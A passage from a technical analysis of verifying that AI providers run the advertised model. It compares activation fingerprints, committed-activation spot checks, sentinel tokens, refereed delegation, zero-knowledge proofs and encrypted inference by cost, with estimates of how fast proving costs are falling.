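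Auditors can use fewer tokens if the provider also sends a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer. Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random matrix that both sides can generate. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from just two tokens. One hard case was detecting a lower-precision attention cache on mismatched GPUs, where Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token for an AUC near 0.999 and TOPLOC needed 32.

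A fingerprint shows that the advertised model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model, then run the finished text through the advertised model to get a valid fingerprint. This could still save money, because the extra run is prefill, which Karvonen and colleagues say can be several times cheaper than decode. Their argument that having to run the advertised model removes the financial incentive therefore seems too strong. Token-DiFR detects the substitution because it checks the choice of each token.

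### Opening a few committed values

A customer without the weights can check a small random part of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe a protocol that works as follows:

1. Someone the customer trusts publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The provider runs the model, commits to all its activations with a tree of hashes, and sends this commitment with the answer.
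3. The customer sends a random number, which selects a path back through the model. The path starts at one number in the output, moves to one of the numbers used to calculate it, and continues to the input.
4. The provider opens every value on the path, together with the inputs and weights that produced it. The customer recalculates each value and compares.

For Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090 GPU, the new protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations and 12.44 milliseconds to check the opened values. When the team ran zkLLM on the same machine, proving took 388 seconds. The new protocol's proof is about 1.7 MB, or 3.4 MB with the model weights added. That GPU needs at least 14 milliseconds to read the weights for one ordinary run, so the commitment adds at most about 40 per cent to the GPU time.

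The protocol replaces cryptographic soundness with an assumption called trace separation. If two models give sufficiently different outputs, their activations should also differ in many places, so a random path is likely to hit an inconsistency. The team compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts. The average difference rose from about 0.01 in the earliest block to 0.27 in the last. In another test, an attacker repeatedly adjusted false activations to fit the committed model. Across about 3.5 million paths, the smallest remaining mismatch was 0.37. The results are encouraging for detecting a different model, but they can't rule out a better forgery. The team leaves the risks with quantised models, where rounding errors could help an attacker avoid detection, for later work.

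A provider that runs the right model and then tampers with the result is much harder to catch. Llama-2 gives a score to each of 32,000 possible tokens. If the provider calculates everything correctly but then raises one score so that a different token is selected, only a path starting at that score will reveal the change, and the customer has a 1 in 32,000 chance of picking it. Checking more paths improves the odds, but each one needs more data. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe full protection for language models as an open problem.

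Weak checks can still deter a provider that only wants to save money. If cheating saves 0.1 cents per request and the check catches one case in 32,000, a fine of more than $32 makes cheating unprofitable.

The customer also has to take part in every check, because the provider must commit before it learns the path. If a hash of the commitment selected the path instead, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider could keep changing its false activations until the hash gave a harmless path. Full proofs rule this out because their soundness is much stronger. Each check also reveals some of the weights and activations, so the protocol isn't zero-knowledge.

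### Test tokens in a private prompt

If the provider can't read the prompt, the customer can hide a test in it. Pal and colleagues propose inserting three "sentinel" tokens at random positions. The customer sets the attention rules so that the sentinels and the real prompt don't affect each other. The provider returns the model's scores at every position, and the customer compares the sentinels' scores with values a trusted party calculated in advance.

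The comparison is very sensitive to changes in the model. Two honest runs differed by at most 10.9 in total across all the scores. Reducing the weights to 8 bits changed the total by at least 3,499, and one more training step changed it by at least 471.

However, the test covers only the sentinels. Secure multi-party computation hides what each token is, but the servers still know how many there are. If they skip one of 131 tokens at random, they have a 98 per cent chance of skipping a real one and passing the test. A second version of the protocol adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to all the real tokens. A small trained program on the customer's device then tries to identify the pattern from the model's output at each position. A server that skips a token has at most a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the right pattern there.

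The second version can also reject honest work. The program identifies the pattern with about 99 per cent accuracy, but the customer accepts the work only if the program is right at every position. If that accuracy applies to each token and the errors are independent, an honest run on 128 tokens would fail about 72 per cent of the time. Allowing a few errors would reduce these failures, but it would also let the servers skip a few tokens.

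The check needs only a few extra tokens of computation, and nearly all the overhead comes from the private inference. Using SIGMA, a two-server system, Pal and colleagues took 22.1 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B on A100 hardware, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. A 100-token reply took 2,260 seconds. The reported time for one token rises only to 22.2 seconds when the delay between the servers increases from 0.05 to 60 milliseconds. This is surprising because the extra 0.1 seconds allows only two or three exchanges of messages, so the long-distance figure needs independent confirmation.

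Newer proof systems have also made the comparison with zkLLM outdated. Sable, for example, proves 4,096 tokens of a model more than four times as large in 92.5 seconds, although on a newer GPU. Hidden tests therefore make sense mainly for customers who already want a private prompt. They also work with homomorphic encryption, which needs only one server. In both cases, Pal and colleagues assume the weights are public.

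### Two providers and a referee

In refereed delegation, two providers run the same request, and the customer assumes that at least one is honest. The customer accepts the answer if both providers agree on it. Otherwise, a referee finds the step where their computations diverged.

Both providers commit to their intermediate results. The referee first compares the results at the halfway point. If they match, the error must be in the second half, and if they differ, there is an error in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until it reaches a single operation where both providers agree on the inputs but not on the output, then calculates that operation itself. A computation with a trillion operations needs about 40 rounds. Anchuri and colleagues present a protocol of this kind for neural networks, and the blockchain systems Arbitrum and Optimism use the same approach.

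The referee does very little work, but running every request twice doubles the GPU time. Another arrangement uses less GPU time by accepting an answer unless somebody challenges it within a set period. This protects customers only if at least one honest party reruns the work, and the answer isn't final until the period ends.

The two providers must also calculate in exactly the same way, or rounding differences alone could start a dispute. Karvonen and colleagues note that special GPU programs can make results identical on one type of hardware, but providers with different GPUs would need something like the integer models used in proofs. Both providers need the weights and can read the prompt. If they collude, or both save money by running the same cheaper model, their answers will agree and the customer will accept them.

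| Method | Cost on top of ordinary inference | What the customer has to trust | Do the weights stay secret? | Does the prompt stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Usually 1–8% of throughput; 14–39% with short replies or unsuitable software | The chip maker, and that nobody has broken into the hardware | Yes, from the host | Yes, from the host |
| Token-DiFR | None for the provider; one prefill pass for each request checked | The auditor's copy of the model, and evidence from many tokens | No, the auditor needs them | No, the provider and auditor read it |
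| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | A few bytes per token, plus one prefill pass for each request checked | The auditor's copy, and that the model which processed the text also wrote it | No, the auditor needs them | No, the provider and auditor read it |
| Committed activations | 5.8 ms to commit, 12.44 ms to check, 3.4 MB to send | Trace separation, and that the provider can't forge activations | No, each check reveals some | No, the provider reads it |
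| Test tokens in a private prompt | A few extra tokens, on top of private inference at about 22 s per token | The precalculated scores, and servers that don't collude | No, they are public | Yes |
| Refereed delegation | A second full run | At least one honest provider | Only from the customer; both providers hold them | No, both providers read it |

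## Deciding whether the overhead is affordable

A provider can budget for proofs by multiplying the GPU time it already uses by the overhead ratio. Passing a 1,024-token request through Llama 4 Maverick with vLLM takes about 0.13 GPU-seconds. FlashProve's proof takes 9.3 GPU-seconds, a ratio of 72. At $3 per GPU-hour, the ordinary run costs about 0.011 cents and the proof 0.78 cents.

### From a ratio to a number of GPUs

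At a ratio of 72, a provider that proves every request needs about 72 busy proving GPUs for each busy serving GPU. The table compares this with ratios of 1.05 (typical of trusted hardware), 2 (running everything twice) and 10,000 (a round figure within Bel-0's range for encrypted inference). The ratio of 72 excludes the ordinary run, while the other three include it. In the table, the chat service handles 10 million requests a day, the insurer makes 100 high-value decisions a day, and the large API provider keeps 10,000 GPUs busy around the clock.

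| Ratio | Chat service, per day | Insurer, per day | API provider, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 15 GPUs, $1,080 | 1 cent | 10,000 GPUs, $720,000 |
| 1.05 | 16 GPUs, $1,140 | 1 cent | 10,500 GPUs, $756,000 |
| 2 | 30 GPUs, $2,170 | 2 cents | 20,000 GPUs, $1.44 million |
| 72 | 1,080 GPUs, $78,000 | 78 cents | 720,000 GPUs, $52 million |
| 10,000 | 150,000 GPUs, $10.8 million | $108 | 100 million GPUs, $7.2 billion |

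The API provider can't prove every request at an overhead of 72 times, because the proving GPUs alone would draw about 500 megawatts at 700 watts each. The insurer can afford any of these overheads. It has too few requests to fill FlashProve's batches of 24, so it would probably prove each decision alone, which takes 59 GPU-seconds and costs about 5 cents.

Whether the chat service can afford proving is less clear-cut than it seems from the ratio alone. A subscriber who sends ten such requests a day would add about $2.30 a month in proving costs, which a $20 subscription might cover but a free service could not. The true figure would be higher, though, because real conversations are often much longer than 1,024 tokens.

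The provider may also need fewer than 72 proving GPUs for each serving GPU it owns, because it must own enough serving GPUs for the busiest hour, while proofs can wait for a quiet one. If peak traffic is twice the average, the chat service needs 30 serving GPUs but still 1,080 for proofs, or 36 per serving GPU. Long replies also lower the ratio, because decoding makes the ordinary run take more GPU time, but neither effect reduces the computation the proofs require.

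### Waiting before the answer or after it

Suppose an ordinary reply takes two seconds. If encrypted inference takes 72 times as long, the customer waits nearly two and a half minutes for the whole reply. With a proof, she can read the reply after two seconds and receive the proof a few minutes later, a delay that hardly matters for most questions to a chatbot.

Because a provider can delay proofs, it can generate them at night, on cheaper GPUs, or only when someone asks. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li) describes a service that proves only the requests an auditor selects. The provider reruns each selected request to recover its intermediate results, so it mainly has to store the prompt, the reply, the random seed and the committed weights. The text for one request takes a few kilobytes.

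A provider can't postpone or skip encrypted work in this way. The server has to finish the encrypted calculation before there is a reply to decrypt, and encrypting 1 per cent of prompts protects only those prompts. Once the provider has read a prompt, no later computation can make it private. A service could therefore accept a GPU-time ratio of 72 for verification but not for encryption.

There are exceptions for both proofs and encryption. If a model's answer triggers a bank transfer, the bank may want to check the proof before sending the money. With FlashProve, that adds about 76 seconds: 59 to generate the proof on a dedicated GPU and 17 to check it. A hospital that summarises records overnight can wait for encrypted inference, if it can afford the cost.

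### Proving one request in a thousand

If a provider proves a random share $s$ of its requests, proving adds $s \times R_{\text{GPU}}$ to its GPU time. At a ratio of 72, proving 1 per cent adds 72 per cent, and proving 0.1 per cent adds 7.2 per cent. If the provider substituted a cheaper model on $k$ replies, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

| Share proved | Added GPU time | 100 substituted replies | 1,000 | 3,000 |
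|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.72% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

For the chat service, proving 0.1 per cent of its replies means 10,000 proofs a day, which would take one GPU about a day. If the service secretly used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its replies, or 100,000 a day, the sample would include about 100 of them, and the service would almost certainly be caught on the first day.

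Sampling protects small customers less well. If a provider cheats only one business that sends 500 requests a month, the chance of detection is 39 per cent a month, even if every reply is a substitute. That business could ask for a higher sampling rate on its own requests, but it would still have no proof for any reply outside the sample.

Sampling is still a cheap deterrent. Substitution saves at most the 0.011-cent cost of the ordinary run. If one reply in 1,000 is checked, a penalty of more than 11 cents for each failed check makes cheating unprofitable.

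These probabilities depend on the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its weights, records every prompt and reply, and regularly publishes a fingerprint of the record. Customers can check that their own replies are in it.
2. An auditor then draws a random number that selects the requests to prove.
3. The provider proves them by a deadline, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

If the provider could predict which requests would be sampled, it would run the advertised model on those and a cheaper one on the rest. If it could alter the record after the sample was drawn, it could use the advertised model to generate new replies for the selected requests. Without a deadline, it could blame a technical fault whenever the sample included a reply from the cheaper model.

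Sampling also doesn't reduce the cost of serving the integer model, which has to answer every request that might be selected. Solberg's tests imply that this model uses 1.7 times as much GPU time per request. With 0.1 per cent of requests sampled, the total increase would be about 77 per cent, with only 7.2 points coming from proofs. A provider that quotes an overhead of 7 per cent is probably leaving out most of the increase, unless it uses a looser check.

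### Costs that a GPU ratio leaves out

FlashProve's proofs are 18.78 MB each. If a provider pays 5 cents per GB to send data, sending one proof costs 0.09 cents, nearly nine times as much as the inference it covers. Checking it takes 21 seconds on one processor thread, or about 0.03 cents at 5 cents per core-hour. Even if generating the proof were free, sending and checking it would cost over ten times as much as the inference itself.

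If the chat service proved everything, it would produce 188 TB of proofs a day. Making one day's proofs would cost $78,000, and storing them for a year would cost about $45,000 at 2 cents per GB a month. Customers would need more than 2,400 processor cores working all day to check each day's proofs. Proving only a 0.1 per cent sample would divide the volume of proofs, both costs and the number of cores by 1,000.

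Memory could be a bigger obstacle than its price suggests. Help Net Security reports 290 GB per prover, so a server running one prover on each of eight GPUs might need 2.3 TB of main memory unless the provers can share one copy of the weights. For encrypted inference, the keys are the larger burden, because Bel-0's take up 45 GB per customer, even for customers who rarely send a query.

Engineering costs hardly depend on the number of requests. Engineers have to build an integer version of each new model, test its accuracy, publish its commitment and keep the prover working. If that takes five engineers at $300,000 a year each, the chat service pays 0.04 cents per request, while the insurer pays $41 per decision. The insurer could afford a 10,000-fold overhead but might not be able to justify the staff, so it would need to buy proofs from a company that spreads this work over many customers.

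### A single-digit budget for training

For proofs about how a developer trained a model, the acceptable overhead is far lower. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang set the limit below 10 per cent, arguing that a larger overhead would not be economically rational for the developer. On a $100 million training run, a 5 per cent overhead adds $5 million, while doubling the cost adds $100 million. The paper cites an earlier estimate that existing proof methods would multiply training costs by about 500,000, or to $50 trillion for the same run.

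The estimated overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is 2 to 10 per cent. Most of that, 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, comes from making the GPUs repeat a calculation with exactly the same rounding. Fingerprinting intermediate results adds 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 TB and adds less than 0.1 per cent. The estimated cost of making the proofs is a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

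The budget is possible only because the design relies on sampling. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and procedure. Devices on the network record fingerprints of the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. After an auditor signs off on part of the record, a random seed selects steps to check. The developer reruns those steps and proves that randomly chosen results are correct, using the same floating-point arithmetic as the GPUs.

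For a matrix product, the auditor checks 4,605 entries of the result. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about $10^{-20}$. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor has just a 37 per cent chance of detecting the change.

The single-digit figure is an estimate, and parts of it look optimistic. Its overhead for exact repetition comes from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Large runs often also split individual matrix products across GPUs, and the existing method for making this repeatable loses 64 to 89 per cent of the communication bandwidth. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable prototype would take about 36 months. They also write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation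 that determines how to adjust the weights) for a model with a million parameters or more. They presumably mean a proof that covers native floating-point arithmetic, because their own review describes a system that proved backpropagation for fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Proving the result of training

An auditor who cares mainly about what the finished model can do may not need a proof of how the developer trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of a test result. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text or the difference in its performance on two groups. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The proof shows the score of the committed weights on those texts.

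With one A100 GPU and 512 tokens of text, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. For the smaller models, the one-off commitment to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds, and the proofs were 17 to 20 MiB. Checking took less than half a second for every model. But the proving times are sums of separate measurements on synthetic numbers and some interpolated values, and the team did not time a complete proof. The sums also seem to leave out the commitments to intermediate values, which the developer has to make for every audit.

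This overhead is very high compared with inference. If the GPU reaches half its maximum rate, the 1.1-billion-parameter model processes 512 tokens in about 7 milliseconds, so its 53-second proof takes over 7,000 times as long. But training that model on a trillion tokens would take roughly 15,000 GPU-hours. A thousand proofs would take about 15 hours, or 0.1 per cent of that time, which is well within a single-digit percentage budget.

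The time also doesn't depend on the length of training. By contrast, Liang and colleagues cite 882 seconds per training step for Kaizen, which proves the training itself, on an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. But zkLLMPoT proves only a test result, which doesn't show how much computing power or which data a developer used for training, so it could not be used to enforce a limit on training compute.

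### A large model that does little work

A valid proof of inference also doesn't show how much computation produced the answer. Gong and colleagues describe how a provider could announce a large architecture but choose secret weights that leave most of it with no effect on the output, so that a much smaller model gives exactly the same answers. The provider could then serve customers with the small model and, if audited, produce a valid proof for the large one. The proof system works as intended, because the committed weights do give that answer.

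The misunderstanding already appears in a glossary from Ledger, which makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency. Gong and colleagues quote the glossary, which describes such a proof as containing the model's size and parameters.

This kind of fraud saves the provider much computation mainly when proofs are rare, because the prover still has to work through the whole announced architecture. Suppose the small model needs a tenth of the large model's computation, and a proof takes 72 times the computation of the large model's ordinary run. If every request needs a proof, using the small model cuts the provider's total per request from 73 times that ordinary run to 72.1 times, a saving of about 1 per cent. If only one request in 1,000 needs a proof, the average falls from 1.072 times to 0.172 times, a saving of 84 per cent.

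The problem doesn't arise with public weights, since anyone can inspect them and a trusted party can publish their commitment. A buyer of a secret model should ignore the advertised parameter count and ask for test results tied to the commitment, either from an outside evaluator or from a proof like zkLLMPoT's. If the small model passes the same tests at the same price, the buyer has lost little. But a regulator that sets rules by model size would still have been deceived, so it would need to inspect the weights or have a trusted party do so.

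### When a full proof is worth buying

Full proofs best suit people who make few decisions with a lot at stake and may later have to convince someone else. An insurer that refuses a large claim could keep the proof and show it to a court years later. The court would need the commitment and a way to tie it to an approved model, but it would not have to trust the insurer's computers or a chip maker. Sampling would probably miss the disputed decision.

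Infobae lists four uses that Anthropic proposes for FlashProve. One, showing that a particular model carried out a security analysis, fits this description. The other three are confirming that the public gets the model an evaluator tested, detecting a compromised server, and helping regulators who allow only approved models. These three concern how a service behaves over time, so sampling should usually be enough, although it could miss a compromise that affects only a few replies.

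Governments that don't trust each other have another reason to accept the overhead of cryptographic methods. Trusted hardware adds far less overhead, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that it is a poor basis for an international agreement because a handful of companies control its design.

The case against full proofs is that most customers could spend the money better. With the GPU time for one proof, a provider could run the same request about 72 more times and compare the answers, or use a much larger model. Either might catch a mistake, which a proof would not do because it is valid even when the model's answer is wrong. Ticong notes that accuracy, safety and suitability for a task all need separate evaluation. Trusted hardware usually reduces throughput by less than a tenth and, unlike a proof, also shields the prompt from the host. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would exclude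 most insurance files.

For an ordinary chat service, trusted hardware combined with proofs for a small random sample of replies seems the better value. The provider could still sell proofs of particular answers to customers who need them, for perhaps 10 cents each. Those customers would have to choose the integer model before asking their question, because the provider might not be able to prove a reply that the ordinary model has already written.

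## How fast the costs are falling

A FlashProve proof for a short request costs about 0.78 cents in GPU time. zkLLM, the leading prover for large models in 2024, would have needed about eight minutes on an A100 to prove the same amount of computation, which would cost 27 cents at $2 an hour. The cost has clearly fallen a lot, but the rate is harder to determine, partly because a widely repeated estimate of zkLLM's cost is about 2,000 times too high.

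### The 18-day proof

The estimate comes from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the activation fingerprints of the same name. zkLLM takes 986 seconds to commit to the weights of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which the provider does once per model. It then takes 803 seconds to make a proof and 3.95 seconds to check it. *TOPLOC* gave the 986 seconds as the time to generate a proof and the 803 seconds as the time to validate it, then multiplied both by 2,000 tokens to get 23 days and 18 days for one reply. Karvonen and colleagues corrected the labels but kept the multiplication.

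The multiplication is the larger mistake, because zkLLM's developers passed 2,048 tokens of web text through the model in each test. The two calculations are:

$$803\ \text{s} \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}606{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 18.6\ \text{days}$$

$$803\ \text{s} \div 2{,}048\ \text{tokens} \approx 0.39\ \text{s per token}$$

A 2,000-token reply to a 48-token prompt fills exactly one such pass, so proving it takes about 13 minutes.

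One pass through the finished text is enough to get the scores for every token, because a language model computes each token's scores only from the tokens before it. The scores for the 500th token are the same whether the text stops there or runs to 2,000 tokens. The 803 seconds probably doesn't include checking that each written token is the one its scores select, but that check should add little time, as in FlashProve.

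With a 2,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token reply, zkLLM would need somewhat more than 27 minutes, because the computation for attention grows faster than the length of the text. It would take 18 days only if the provider made a new full-length proof for every token.

Karvonen and colleagues also cite 2,646 seconds per token for proving Llama-2-7B with ZKTorch. This figure does cover a single token, since *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) lists a one-token input for that model. Multiplying it by the length of a reply is still unsafe, because a one-token proof includes fixed work that a longer proof would spread over several tokens. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the whole proof for a two-token input took 1,398 seconds.

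### A series from 2024 to 2026

ZKML, presented in 2024, is a general-purpose compiler that turns many kinds of model into equations for a PlonK-style proof system. zkLLM, from the same year, has its own protocol for attention and runs on a GPU. ZKTorch (July 2025) is general-purpose, like ZKML. It breaks a model into small standard operations, proves each one, and merges the proofs. It covers 61 types of layer, including those in image and speech models. zkGPT (August 2025), built by Qu and colleagues, is specialised for models like GPT-2, which it proves in under 25 seconds.

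To compare them, divide the proving time by the number of tokens in the proof and then by the number of active parameters. For zkLLM on the 13-billion-parameter model, this gives

$$\frac{803\ \text{s}}{2{,}048 \times 13\ \text{billion}} \approx 30\ \text{picoseconds}.$$

The last column of the table converts the time into money, which also adjusts for hardware. It uses assumed hourly prices of $2 for an A100, $3 for an H100, $2.50 for an RTX PRO 6000 and 5 cents for each CPU core. For zkLLM, at 30 picoseconds per parameter per token, a million tokens take about 30,000 GPU-seconds per billion parameters and cost $17.

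| System | Model | Tokens in the proof | Hardware | Proving time | Picoseconds per active parameter per token | Cost per million tokens, for each billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 124 million | probably 32 | 16-core CPU | 4,026 s | 1 million | $225,000 |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30 | $17 |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 | 32-core CPU, 4 TB of memory | 2,645.5 s | 378,000 | $168,000 |
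| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | probably 32 | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | 5,500 | $1,200 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 221 s | 0.56 | $0.47 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | $0.48 |

The ZKML time comes from Qu and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues quote 159 seconds per token for ZKML on GPT-2, or 1.3 million picoseconds per parameter, so the assumption of 32 tokens seems about right. *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, by Li, Liang and Dong, cites an even earlier study in which proving one word from a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 90 hours, or about 216 million picoseconds per parameter if the proof covered a single token.

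The normalised times in the table don't fall steadily. They rise by a factor of about 12,500 between zkLLM in 2024 and ZKTorch in 2025, even though ZKTorch is six times as fast as ZKML on the same machine. ZKTorch supports far more kinds of model, runs on a CPU, and could spread its fixed work over only one token.

The number of tokens alone can change the normalised figure by more than a factor of ten. In Qu and colleagues' tests, zkLLM took 15.8 seconds to prove GPT-2, presumably on the same 32 tokens. In its developers' own tests, it took 73.9 seconds to prove OPT-125M, a model of almost the same size, on 2,048 tokens. The second proof covered 64 times as many tokens but took less than five times as long, so the normalised figure falls from about 4,000 picoseconds to 290.

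Dividing by parameter count introduces a similar distortion. OPT-13B has 104 times as many parameters as OPT-125M, but zkLLM took less than ten times as long to prove it. On the same machine, ZKTorch took 880 seconds to prove a single token for the 110-million-parameter BERT and 2,645.5 seconds for Llama-2-7B, so BERT took 21 times as long per parameter.

### Between two and seven times a year

The next table gives the yearly rates implied by different pairs of systems. For zkLLM, the calculation starts from its conference publication in October 2024.

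| Comparison | Total fall | Years | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM to FlashProve, batch of 24 | 54 times | 2.05 | 7 times |
| zkLLM to Sable, one text | 43 times | about 2.1 | 6 times |
| zkLLM to FlashProve, one request | 8 times | 2.05 | 3 times |
| ZKML to ZKTorch, GPT-2 on the same machine | 6 times | 1.25 | 4 times |
| ZKML to zkGPT, GPT-2 | 185 times | 1.3 | 50 times |
| zkGPT to DeepProve, GPT-2 on different CPUs | at most 2 times | about 1 | at most 2 times |

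For large models on one GPU, a reasonable estimate is that costs fall by a factor of two to seven each year. Counting from zkLLM's preprint in April 2024 lowers the yearly factor in the first row from seven to about five, and in the third row from three to just over two.

The 50-fold rate comes from replacing a general-purpose system with one designed for GPT-2, a switch that designers can make only once. DeepProve's much smaller gain over zkGPT, another specialised system, is probably a better guide to the gains that follow such a switch.

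Estimating the rate more precisely would require several systems that prove the same model on the same GPU, with texts of the same length. The rows here differ in almost everything, including what the proof covers. For example, zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights, but Sable doesn't. A rate fitted to these six points would depend mostly on which systems happened to publish results.

### Protocols, GPU code, hardware and model design

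Sable and zkLLM are the best pair for separating the effect of hardware from that of protocols and code, because both proved inference on a single long text with a dense model. Sable's GPU does 32-bit arithmetic roughly six times as fast as zkLLM's A100 but reads memory only slightly faster. Hardware could therefore account for a factor of 1.2 to 6 in the 43-fold fall, leaving a factor of 7 to 36 for protocols and code.

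Protocols probably gain some speed by using smaller numbers. zkLLM calculates with numbers of about 254 bits, while Sable uses 31-bit numbers. *Polyhedra Sets Sights on Ethereum Roadmap & ZKML*, a Polyhedra announcement published by The Block, gives times for part of a sumcheck with 134 million gates. On an H100, it took 114.6 milliseconds with 254-bit numbers and 16.4 milliseconds in a field built from a small prime, a sevenfold difference. On one CPU thread, the difference was twentyfold.

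In the same tests, the H100 GPU was between 919 and 2,826 times as fast as a single CPU thread. A provider would use the whole CPU, so a comparison with 64 threads is fairer. If those threads ran perfectly in parallel, the H100 would be 14 to 44 times as fast. An RTX 4090, a gaming card, finished the 254-bit test in 75.9 milliseconds, faster than the far more expensive H100, whose extra matrix units evidently don't help much with this arithmetic. However, the RTX 4090 ran out of memory on a test four times as large.

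A change in protocol made ZKTorch faster. Each of its small proofs contains an algebraic claim, and the prover can merge two claims by adding them with random multipliers. If either claim is false, the merged one will almost certainly be false too. The earlier Mira method merges proofs one after another, while ZKTorch merges them in pairs, so 1,024 proofs need 10 rounds instead of 1,023, and the merges within each round can run at the same time. This cut proving time from 8,663 to 1,398 seconds for GPT-J and from 5,976 to 2,646 seconds for Llama-2-7B. ZKTorch also replaces some patterns of operations with more efficient equivalents, such as computing the activation function GeLU with one lookup instead of six. On real models, these replacements make proving up to 4.8 times as fast.

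Protocol improvements don't require a new generation of chips, and new ideas for them may arrive faster than before. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports Anthropic's claim that its model, Claude, produced the system's improvements by finding new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but anyone can inspect the released code.

Changes to the model could also reduce the computation needed for proofs. Li and colleagues propose using ternary networks, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The prover can skip the zeros, and multiplying by 1 or −1 needs only an addition or a subtraction. Their theoretical estimate is that this would make proving the weight-matrix products 45 times as fast.

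The effect on a whole proof depends on the share of proving time spent on the weights. FlashProve needs roughly 52 seconds of fixed work per batch plus 7 seconds per request. If all the fixed work became 45 times as fast, a single request would take 8 seconds instead of 59, but a batch of 24 would take 169 seconds instead of 220, which is only 1.3 times as fast. The gain for zkGPT would be smaller, since weight-matrix products took 3 per cent of its proving time before optimisation.

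### Packing, GPU libraries and chips for encryption

The gains in encrypted inference are easier to separate, because several teams changed one thing at a time.

| Driver | Comparison | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Packing | Cachemir's interleaved copies against slots filled with zeros, one matrix product, partly estimated | 12 |
| Packing | THEMIS against THOR's method, Llama 3 8B on one H100 | 4.5 |
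| GPU software | TurboFHE against THOR's original program, BERT on one A100 | 24.5 |
| Newer GPU | TurboFHE on an H100 against an A100, BERT | 1.6 |

These factors overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the progress. With Llama running on the same H100, the fastest published pass is 17.5 times as fast as THOR's method, but it benefits from both better packing and better software.

THOR dates from late 2024, so a 24.5-fold gain by 2026 means a roughly fivefold gain each year, all of it from software. Much of that probably came from a one-off clean-up of research code. Another year of software work may bring a gain closer to TurboFHE's 2.5-fold improvement over the earlier Cerium framework. A range of 2.5 to 5 times a year seems fair, but it is based on even less evidence than the range for proofs. Text generation has too few measurements to show a trend, since Cachemir and Bel-0 both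 appeared in 2026 and ran on different GPUs.

Chips designed for encrypted computation could bring a larger speedup. Intel demonstrated one, Heracles, in February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*, Intel found it 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon processor on seven basic operations. The chip has 8,192 arithmetic lanes running at 1.2 GHz, which gives 9.8 trillion modular operations a second. It reaches 29.5 trillion in number-theoretic transforms, presumably because each step combines a multiplication, an addition and a subtraction.

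Those speedups are for single operations and are measured against a CPU. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, Cachemir was 158 times as fast on an A100 GPU as on a CPU. If that CPU was similar to Intel's Xeon, and if Heracles kept its full advantage throughout a model, Heracles would be about 7 to 35 times as fast as the A100.

Heracles would probably not keep that advantage. It has 48 GB of fast memory, while one customer's keys for Bel-0 take up 45 GB and the converted weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up hundreds of gigabytes. The chip would have to wait for data from the host computer or recompute it. Work outside the seven operations would also limit the gain. If that work took 2 per cent of the original running time and got no faster, the whole program could speed up by at most 50 times. But Heracles draws 176 watts, a quarter of an H100's 700, so it could save money even at the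 same speed.

Two other designs have yet to run an encrypted program on finished hardware:

| Design | Status | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Heracles | Working chip, demonstrated by Intel | 1,074 to 5,547 times a 24-core CPU, on seven operations |
| FHECore | Simulated addition to an A100 GPU | 2.12 times an ordinary A100, on complete programs |
| Niobium's accelerator | Planned for Samsung's 8-nanometre process | None published |

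FHECore's gain is much smaller than Heracles's, but it applies to complete programs and is relative to a GPU. Daksha and colleagues estimate that the new unit would enlarge the A100's chip by only 2.4 per cent and halve the time for bootstrapping. They argue that adding such a unit to GPUs is more practical than building custom chips, which take years and millions of dollars to design while encryption algorithms keep changing. But a GPU maker would have to agree to add it. Niobium (2026) expects its accelerator to be the first commercially viable one, but its announcement gives no speed or delivery date.

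### Ordinary inference gets cheaper too

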